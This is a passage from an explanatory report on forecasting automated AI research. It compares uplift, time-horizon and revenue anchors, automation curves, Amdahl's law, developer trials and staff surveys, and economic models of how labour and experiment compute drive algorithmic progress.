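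The doubling time comes mainly from the same kind of survey. Anthropic staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, or almost 3.6 doublings, which is about one every two months. But the second survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Using the release date that trend would have predicted gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. If staff exaggerate the part above 1 by a constant factor, the doubling time stays the same, but if their exaggeration has been growing, the estimate is too short. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the pace was slower than the surveys suggested.

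The chief advantage of uplift over time horizons is that disagreement about the threshold matters less. The AI Futures Project's full model has a median uplift of 32 at automated coding. Kokotajlo used 20 because the full model doesn't account for companies using AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. Replacing 20 with 32 adds only 0.7 of a doubling, or three and a half months, whereas time horizon thresholds range from one month to 100 years, a difference of more than ten doublings.

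That narrow range may be too reassuring, though, because the figures of 20 and 32 depend on a particular account of how human and AI labour combine. Uplift compares people with AI to people without it, while the milestone compares AI alone to people alone. A company whose AI slightly outproduces its engineers could therefore have an automated coder even if using both only triples the engineers' output. In another company, engineers might produce 20 times as much with AI and still be indispensable because they do something that AI cannot do at all.

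In the full model, as METR describes it, the automated share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100% (105% by default), so AI can do all coding tasks at some finite level of effective compute. The forecasters fit the curve to present uplift and its growth rate, so the threshold comes from the fit rather than being chosen directly. Near the threshold, uplift in this model rises faster than exponentially, which the simple calculation leaves out.

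### Extending revenue

A company's revenue is easy to measure, and the oldest form of this method extrapolates it over time. The AI Futures Project noted in December 2025 that revenue at frontier AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This extrapolation is better evidence of when AI might do most of the world's work than of when it can replace coders.

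The August 2026 version instead treats the leading AI developer's revenue as a function of capability. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the trend continues, the score at the milestone is

ECI at the milestone = ECI now + 15 × log₁₀(revenue at the milestone / revenue now)

If a forecaster expects the first company with an automated coder to earn 50 times as much as the leading developer does now, the index has to rise by about 25 points. Tying revenue to capability lets the forecast date reflect a slowdown in building data centres or faster research due to AI, which an extrapolation over time would leave out.

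Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected it to slow, and their median estimate of current growth was five- to sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year while the index still gains 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to a 19-point gain in the index instead of 15, and the 50-fold rise corresponds to about 33.

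No particular level of revenue marks the arrival of automated coding. A company might keep its first automated coder for its own research and earn nothing from it directly, or it might earn a great deal from models that help with office work but still need engineers to supervise their code. The forecasters gave the most weight to uplift, partly because they found it easier to say what level of uplift corresponds to an automated coder.

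### Agreement between the methods

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates for automated coding. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. Lifland and colleagues called the agreement "a somewhat encouraging sign" but remained very uncertain.

How encouraging it is depends on whether the methods can go wrong separately. If each estimate has a typical error of s and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the three has a typical error of

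s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If the three methods' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and their average has an error of 0.58s. If ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.93s, so averaging three methods is hardly better than using one.

The three anchors are probably highly correlated. All three use the same projection of effective compute to turn a threshold into a date, so an error in that projection moves every date in the same direction. They also rely on data from the same few years and largely the same models. A release that is unusually good at coding can lengthen time horizons, raise uplift and bring in customers together. *METR Time Horizons* notes that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, and leans towards calling this a coincidence. If so, much of the agreement between the anchors could end when one of the trends changes.

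The same person's expectations also affect all three thresholds. Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon after trying a new model, which shows how a general impression of progress can affect one input. That impression could just as easily affect the uplift or revenue he associates with automated coding. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unknowingly chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters. A better test would have a different person choose the inputs for each method without knowing the others' choices.

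The overall forecasts suggest that the predicted date depends a lot on who is forecasting. In August, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, although all three used the same model and the same three anchors. These medians include adjustments for what the model leaves out. Brain-based estimates are more independent because their thresholds don't come from recent trends in AI, but they still need an estimate of software efficiency to produce a date.

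Although the forecasters agreed, the same result surprised them all. Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold acceleration that they inferred from METR's measurements in November.

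## How effective compute becomes automated work and faster research

AI starts to speed up research well before it reaches a threshold such as automated coding. To estimate the speedup, a model needs a curve for the share of work AI can do at each level of effective compute and a rule for converting that share into faster research.

### The automation curve

Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, uses this curve:

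f = σ(v × (log E − log E_half)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

As before, f is the automated share of research tasks and E is effective compute. E_half is the effective compute at which f is 50%. The logarithm is natural, and v is the slope. When E grows from E_half by a factor of e^(1/v), f rises from 50% to 73%.

The curve is easier to work with as a ratio of automated tasks to remaining ones:

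f / (1 − f) = (E / E_half)^v

This ratio is 1 when AI can do half of the tasks and 99 when it can do 99% of them. Going from 50% to 99% therefore takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute, or about e^(4.6/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, and the required increase in compute depends heavily on where in that range 1/v falls.

| 1/v | Growth in E needed to go from 50% to 99% | Years at 13-fold growth a year |
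|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1,000-fold | 2.7 |
| 3 | about 1 million-fold | 5.4 |
| 4.2 | about 240 million-fold | 7.5 |

The 13-fold growth comes from Kwa's assumptions for early 2026. The table leaves out the feedback from automation, which would shorten all three times. The starting value of f affects these times less than the slope does. Kwa thinks f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and starting from 25% adds 1.3 years to the time in the middle row.

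Kwa chose an S-shaped curve because it is the simplest function that keeps a share between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that, once AI does more than half of the research, each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left. If 1/v is 3, for example, each tenfold rise in E eventually automates a little over half of the remaining tasks. The range for v is an educated guess, based on other models and on asking around. David Rein, a colleague at METR, would raise its lower end from 1.5 to 2.1. Kwa suggests measuring v by repeating uplift studies over several years, or by giving older models the tasks people now give to newer ones.

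Unlike Kwa's curve, the AI Futures Project's curve for coding tasks reaches full automation, because its ceiling is 105%. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always have to do some important coding tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic.

Those five percentage points make a large difference. With a 105% ceiling and 1/v at 3, going from 50% to full automation takes an 11,000-fold rise in effective compute, or 3.6 years at the same growth rate. Kwa's curve takes 5.4 years to reach 99%. The AI Futures Project fits its slope to other data, so its forecasts don't differ from Kwa's by exactly this much. Kwa calls the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary", and his own ceiling is a deliberately conservative assumption. We don't yet have data that could show which ceiling is right, because the curves differ most at levels of automation that AI has not reached.

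### Amdahl's law

To turn the automated share into uplift, Kwa uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people, all the work together gets done 5.3 times as fast, or about 10 times as fast if AI does its share almost instantly. Kwa assumes that automated tasks never delay the rest of the work, which reduces the speedup formula to 1 / (1 − f), where f is the automated share of the work.

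Under this formula, automating the first fifth of the tasks gives an uplift of only 1.25, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 50 to 100. Each gain depends on the proportion of the remaining work that AI takes over. A company could automate most of its research and see fairly little benefit, then speed up a great deal as AI learned the last few tasks. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* describes an early case of such a bottleneck, in which staff began to merge so much more code that human review of it became the constraint.

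Combining Amdahl's law with the automation curve gives a simple result:

uplift − 1 = (E / E_half)^v

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially, as Kokotajlo assumed when he used uplift as an anchor. At 13-fold annual growth, that part doubles every 4.9 months if 1/v is 1.5, every 9.7 months if it is 3 and every 13.6 months if it is 4.2. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months is therefore at the fast end of Kwa's range. The two may still be compatible, since his estimate is for coders and Kwa's range covers all research tasks, some of which are probably harder to automate than coding.

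Amdahl's law allows no substitution between tasks. In practice, an AI that lacks the judgement to pick the best design might write ten versions and test them all, so that plentiful automated work partly makes up for a missing skill. The AI Futures Project's model allows a small amount of this. With its default setting, and in the limiting case where AI labour on automated tasks is unlimited, coding uplift is

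1 / (1 − f)^1.5

This gives 2.8 instead of 2 when AI can do half of the coding tasks, and 32 instead of 10 when it can do 90%. The model's actual values are lower because AI is only somewhat faster than people at a task it has just become able to do, and speeds up as effective compute grows. But even weak substitution can matter a lot near full automation, so Kwa's assumption of no substitution makes his model more cautious.

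### Coders, researchers and overall progress

A claim that AI makes a company "4 times as productive" can refer to its coders, all of its research labour or the overall pace of AI progress. It can also compare AI's effect to having people work faster or to having more people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Ryan Greenblatt, April 2026) carefully defines these different meanings.

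A *serial* uplift of 4 means that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone do everything, including meetings, four times as fast without AI. A *parallel* uplift of 4 means that AI is as useful as having four times as many similar staff. A parallel uplift is worth less than a serial uplift of the same size because people have to coordinate and can't do every step at once. In the AI Futures Project's model, a parallel uplift of 4 for coders is equivalent to a serial uplift of about 2. Kwa's 1 / (1 − f) is a parallel uplift, since it represents more people on each remaining task.

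Suppose AI makes coding 4 times as fast, and researchers used to spend half their time on it. By Amdahl's law, their work as a whole goes 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt's rough rule is that the rate of software progress is proportional to

(serial labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

so with the same compute, 1.6 times the labour gives 1.3 times the software progress. Greenblatt also attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3, or 1.2 times as fast as before. The same AI has sped up coders by a factor of 4, all research labour by 1.6 and progress by 1.2.

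If the factor of 4 had applied to all research labour, software progress would be about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Mistaking a figure for coders for one that covers all researchers would therefore lead someone to expect an overall gain of 75% instead of 20%. The exponents are also uncertain. Greenblatt finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the 1.75 to 1.3 or 2.1.

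People also disagree about how much uplift would double the pace of progress, which Anthropic's safety policy treats as a threshold. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling the pace takes a serial uplift of 5.3 for all research labour, and he says it takes about 8 under the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if the observed figure was 4. Redwood Research finds this very hard to believe and asks Anthropic to publish the model behind the estimate.

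These conversions can be reversed, to infer an uplift from a measured acceleration of progress, only if other inputs stay fixed. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this has happened at Anthropic and that the added compute accounts for much of its recent speed.

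The share of code that AI writes, another common figure, doesn't measure any of the three speedups. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50% of merged lines, and closer to 90% including single-use scripts. According to Anthropic, the share of merged code was over 80% by May 2026. If lines of code were tasks, 80% would imply an uplift of 5 by Amdahl's law, but the lines that AI writes may be the easy ones.

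### Trials with developers

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two randomised trials that METR ran to measure AI's effect on coders. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

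The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more), an uplift of 1.22. Among the new developers it cut the time by 4% (interval from 15% less to 9% more), an uplift of 1.04. Both intervals include no effect.

METR (2026) considers the second result unreliable. Some developers stayed away because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One didn't submit tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would speed up most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how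 long any one task had taken.

Both trials used AI from 2025, and the participants were maintaining open-source software, which is quite different from research at an AI company. The trials give a rough lower limit for coding uplift in late 2025 and provide little evidence about 2026.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which everyone used AI, so no one could refuse to take part for the main reason, having to work without it. The pilot randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

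That speedup is relative to an older model, Opus 4.6, so it has to be multiplied by whatever uplift Opus 4.6 already gave. It also comes from a single task with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of task AI is unusually good at. On a similar exercise in Anthropic's article, Mythos Preview sped up training code about 52-fold without help, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Uplift across all research is probably much lower. But the design can track how quickly uplift rises from model to model, which the earlier trials no longer could.

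### What staff report

Surveys give higher figures. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. In an earlier survey about Opus 4.6, the answers of 16 staff ranged from 1.3 to 8 times and averaged 2.5.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4. Greenblatt thinks it was much lower. In April he guessed that serial uplift was 1.55 for all research labour and 1.75 for research engineering, and he believed that well-informed Anthropic staff would put the first figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he had believed serial uplift was 4, he would have shortened his median estimate of the time until an automated coder from 4 years to about 1.3.

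One likely cause of the gap is that people report speed, although value is the more relevant measure. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about both. The median respondent thought that AI made their tasks 3 times as fast, but the median estimates for value were that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. AI makes it easy to do tasks that weren't worth doing before, and these tasks count fully towards the reported speedup but add much less value.

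Anthropic's article describes a possible example of useful work that nobody would have spent the time on without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years. Anthropic's poll tried to exclude such work by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, but METR suspects that respondents instead thought about the tasks they now do with AI.

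METR's respondents estimated the uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The part above 1 doubled about every seven months over the first year. With 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, this corresponds to a 1/v of 2.1, well within Kwa's range. Respondents expected the part above 1 to double only about every 20 months over the second year. Neither Kwa's curve nor Kokotajlo's extrapolation includes such a slowdown, though respondents might be bad at forecasting exponential growth.

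All of these figures could be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know best how unreliable such answers can be, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents gave figures of 10 or more on at least two questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The first developer trial is the only study METR knows of that both surveyed people and measured their speed, and its participants overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. The trial used early 2025 AI, so subtracting 40 points from a 2026 answer would be a mistake. METR recommends surveying managers and asking about value.

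### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as many lines of code per day as they had before 2025. Anthropic itself says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR note from July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what it implies for researchers. If w is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and M is the growth in code output, the simplest economic model gives a serial uplift for researchers of

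U = M^w

This assumes that AI helps only with code. With w at 0.5, roughly the median answer from people he asked, U is √8, or about 2.83.

The simplest model fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing. Kwa varied this using the elasticity of substitution, ε. It is 0 if code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, and it rises as one can more easily replace the other.

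| ε | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly depends on whether code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If it can't, researchers who code faster will shift time to other work, so they need an enormous speedup per hour to produce 8 times as much code. If it can, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The effects cancel almost exactly when M is close to e², or 7.4.

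Kwa's own forecasting model from February assumes that ε is 0 for research tasks. If that were true, code output could at most double, however fast coding became, because researchers would have no use for more code. Either some substitution is possible after all, or AI also speeds up the other work, or most of the extra code adds very little.

The estimate is much less robust to changes in w, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa holds at 0.5 throughout. The uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. The uplift exceeds 2 only if the share was more than one third.

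A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with it. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level within two quarters, after AI was already writing most of the code.

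Researchers may also write code that barely matters, because it takes little effort or because they enjoy it. Some of the new code may belong to products such as Claude Code and have little to do with research. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the rest might be nearly worthless. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, for an uplift of 1.6. Neither discount is extreme, so his objection seems serious. Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone was probably above 2, with a central estimate of 2.5. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's original figure of 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

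By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.5 for all research labour would make software progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 times as fast. An uplift that high would still be consistent with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes as describing AI's contribution as "well short of" a doubling of overall progress.

Estimates of AI's uplift to research labour in spring 2026 range from Greenblatt's 1.55 to the 4 in Anthropic's poll. If uplift equals 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of research tasks AI can do, these estimates imply a share between 35% and 75%. On Kwa's curve with 1/v = 3, reaching the higher share takes about 160 times as much effective compute as reaching the lower one, or about two years of growth at 13-fold a year.

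## How research effort becomes better algorithms

Automation raises research effort, but a forecast also needs a rule for how much better the algorithms become as a result. Most of these models use the same equation for that step:

S′ = R × S^(1 − β)

As before, S is software efficiency and R is research effort. S′ is the increase in S per year. Economists call this the Jones model, after Charles Jones, who developed it in the 1990s to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate used earlier, R / S^β.

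The exponent β determines how fast research gets harder. If β is 1, a company whose software has become twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. If β is 0.3, it needs only 23% more effort, and if β is 0, it needs no extra effort. Kwa's model for METR uses a range of 0.3 to 1.

Modellers can't observe β directly, but they can infer it from growth rates. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, β equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has grown threefold a year, which makes β equal to 1. To measure growth in effort, they propose averaging the growth of staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by spending, though companies don't publish the weights. The estimate also depends on the growth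 rate of efficiency, which is disputed. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same growth in effort implies a β of 0.48.

### Why a lasting speedup fades

Suppose research effort and software efficiency both grow threefold a year and β is 1. AI then permanently doubles research effort relative to its previous path. The speed of software progress doubles at once. But efficiency now rises faster, so researchers reach the harder problems sooner, and the extra effort achieves less and less. After one year, progress is only 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI, and after two years 1.06 times. The software ends up twice as efficient as it would have been, a lead of about seven and a half months that never gets longer.

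To keep progress at double speed, research effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. AI's uplift to research effort would therefore have to triple every year.

The timelines model behind AI 2027 left this out. It treated a lasting twofold uplift as a lasting doubling of the growth rate, which is the same as setting β to zero and otherwise holding effort constant. Under that assumption, software efficiency in the example above would rise 81-fold in two years, compared with 17-fold under the research equation and 9-fold without AI. The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that its members hadn't realised they were making this assumption.

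Their revised model moved the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using Lifland's median parameter values in both versions. About two of the five years came from a smaller effect of automation before that milestone. Those two years include the correction for diminishing returns and lower estimates of how much AI helps along the way. The estimates fell partly because the old model had a bug. New parameter estimates added about a year, and slower projected growth in compute and staff added about another. The last year came from including experiment compute, since the old model counted only labour as an input to software progress.

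### Labour and experiment compute

The simplest way to combine labour and experiment compute into R is a Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^α × X^ζ

L is research labour, human and AI, and X is experiment compute (C in Kwa's model). A 1% rise in labour raises research effort by α%, and a 1% rise in experiment compute raises it by ζ%. Kwa assumes that the exponents α and ζ add up to between 0.8 and 1, with α making up 12% to 35% of the sum. In Greenblatt's rule, labour's share is 55%.

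In a Cobb-Douglas function these percentages stay the same however unbalanced the inputs become. A company with a million AI researchers and a handful of chips would still gain α% from another 1% of researchers, which is hard to believe. The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, allows for shortages:

R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on labour, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of chips caps research effort. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

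In the table, labour rises a hundredfold while experiment compute stays fixed. The two inputs have equal weight, and research effort starts at 1.

| σ | ρ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 | No ceiling |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 6.8 | About 100 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
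| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

The same hundredfold increase in labour could speed up software progress 35-fold or not at all. Any speedup then fades because of diminishing returns. If β is 1 and labour doesn't rise again, progress returns to its original speed once software efficiency has risen by the factor in the third column. This gain is 35-fold in the top row, but only twofold if σ is 0.5.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case where ρ is −0.2, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still be an enormous acceleration, so showing that labour and compute are complements doesn't show that takeoff would be slow. It also matters how high the ceiling on the speed-up is, and this depends heavily on the weights given to labour and compute. Reducing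 labour's weight from one half to one third lowers the ceiling from 32-fold to 7.6-fold. A company that is already short of chips is closer to its ceiling than one short of researchers.

The AI Futures Project uses a CES function with a median ρ of −0.15 and a plausible range that includes zero. When Kwa asked why the group hadn't just used Cobb-Douglas, Lifland replied, roughly, that it implausibly implies infinite progress if compute becomes infinite while labour stays constant. Kwa finds this less implausible. He thinks infinite compute might let developers reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and later find algorithms that would take people billions of years with present compute.

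This disagreement about σ has little effect on the date of automated research. In Kwa's simulations, the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100. It barely changes in the simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, because chips and automated labour grow at about the same pace. After full automation, a company could multiply its AI workforce much faster than anyone could build chips, so the value of σ would matter a great deal.

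### The same data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They gathered figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year.

Their method relies on changes in relative prices. Compute has become far cheaper compared with staff. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. In the CES model, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible follows the rule

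log(X / L) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu got a slope of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this estimate labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a large AI workforce could keep speeding up research with the chips it already had.

They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments get bigger as frontier models do. They replaced X with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest training run, which is proportional to X / C. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments at frontier scale.

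The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at frontier scale became more expensive. Companies bought so much more compute as its price fell that labour's share of spending fell too, as one would expect if compute and labour are substitutes. Frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies kept paying for them, and labour's share fell even though labour had become the relatively cheaper input, as happens when companies can't replace one input with the other.

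Neither estimate is reliable, mainly because companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used one third as much compute as training for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By the estimate cited earlier, OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. If the assumed ratio is wrong by a constant factor, the slope doesn't change, but if the true ratio changed over time, the slope would be distorted. This is a particular problem for the second version, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

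The contrast held in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. For DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. However, the first estimate dropped to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar in all cases, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies complements rather than substitutes. With a standard error of 0.10, it is also compatible with 1, the Cobb-Douglas case.

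One statistical argument favours the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the slope, but the slope changed completely. The test is weak because it has only 27 observations and nearly all the variables rose together. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions.

### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

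The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and they might get better at it with more work. But they may learn little from small runs about scale-dependent methods such as the transformer.

Whitfill and Wu's model includes a term for extrapolation from small experiments to frontier scale. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is as informative as a full-size run, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed factor of a thousand doesn't remove the compute bottleneck, because the number of experiments still can't grow without more chips. But if AI researchers learned to extrapolate from runs a millionth of the frontier's size, the same chips would support a thousand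 times as many experiments as before, and labour would be replacing compute.

Better software could also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. When software efficiency doubles, the company can train a model of a given capability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments at that level. If those experiments remain useful, labour and experiments both grow as software improves, and a shortage of chips matters much less. If researchers instead have to test ideas at the new frontier, they can't run any more experiments than before, because the same improvement also makes the company's largest models more capable. Chan and colleagues point out that this is why the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version remains despite algorithmic progress.

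The AI Futures Project expects that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would shift towards research that needs more thought and less compute. Data from 2014 to 2024 can't show how far a company could take this shift, because no company then had so much labour relative to compute.

Some delays don't depend on the number of chips. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed to AI 2027, argued in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) that real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, and that this would slow automated research considerably. In a CES function, a thousand chips running for a day count the same as one chip running for a thousand days. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the single chip takes far longer, and in both cases extra labour doesn't help while researchers wait for results.

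### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill (2025) then argued, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that more statistics on the same kind of data would not settle the matter. Whitfill and Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. Under Cobb-Douglas, adding labour alone would then have only a third of the effect of adding labour and compute together, which is enough to reverse some conclusions about whether progress would accelerate after full automation.

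They also list problems with measuring the inputs to the research equation. The number of published papers is a poor measure of effort. Counting only language papers also leaves out ideas from computer vision that have benefited language models. Counting a company's own staff and compute leaves out what it learns from academics. For output, researchers have little more than an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they have to assume steady progress.

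The equation may also fail when research inputs grow very quickly. Economists developed it for inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, while an AI workforce might grow by orders of magnitude. With Cobb-Douglas, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a researcher known for his work on the early GPT models, would have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a more realistic version, in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve at once, but it is harder to fit to data.

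Ho and Whitfill would rather give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group improves an algorithm. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since addressed the data question, though only at small scale. The scaling tests are the most relevant to the bottleneck, but the decisive ones need as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

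The main question was still open a year later. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published the following month, left experiment compute out of its model and deferred it to future research. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute they give their own teams. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

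The survey would be cheap, but it might not distinguish between the values of σ that matter. With the equal weights used in the table, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.58. Few managers could estimate their team's output precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, research effort increases 2-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold for the same three values. An experiment would therefore be more informative if it made labour very plentiful relative to compute. AI labour makes that possible if the AI is good enough to replace researchers.

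### When compute growth slows

If algorithms improve mainly through experiments, a slowdown in chips reduces effective compute in two ways. Training runs grow more slowly, and so does software efficiency, because researchers can test fewer ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. Its research equation omits labour, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Once software progress reaches a steady pace in the model, its growth rate is proportional to that of experiment compute.

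For example, suppose training and experiment compute both grow fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, and software efficiency grows 0.95 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues take this ratio from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI. Effective compute then grows 1.36 orders of magnitude a year and takes 2.9 years to rise by four orders of magnitude. If compute growth halves to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, software growth also halves, and the same rise takes 5.9 years. A forecaster who assumed that software efficiency would keep growing at its old rate would have expected 3.9 years.

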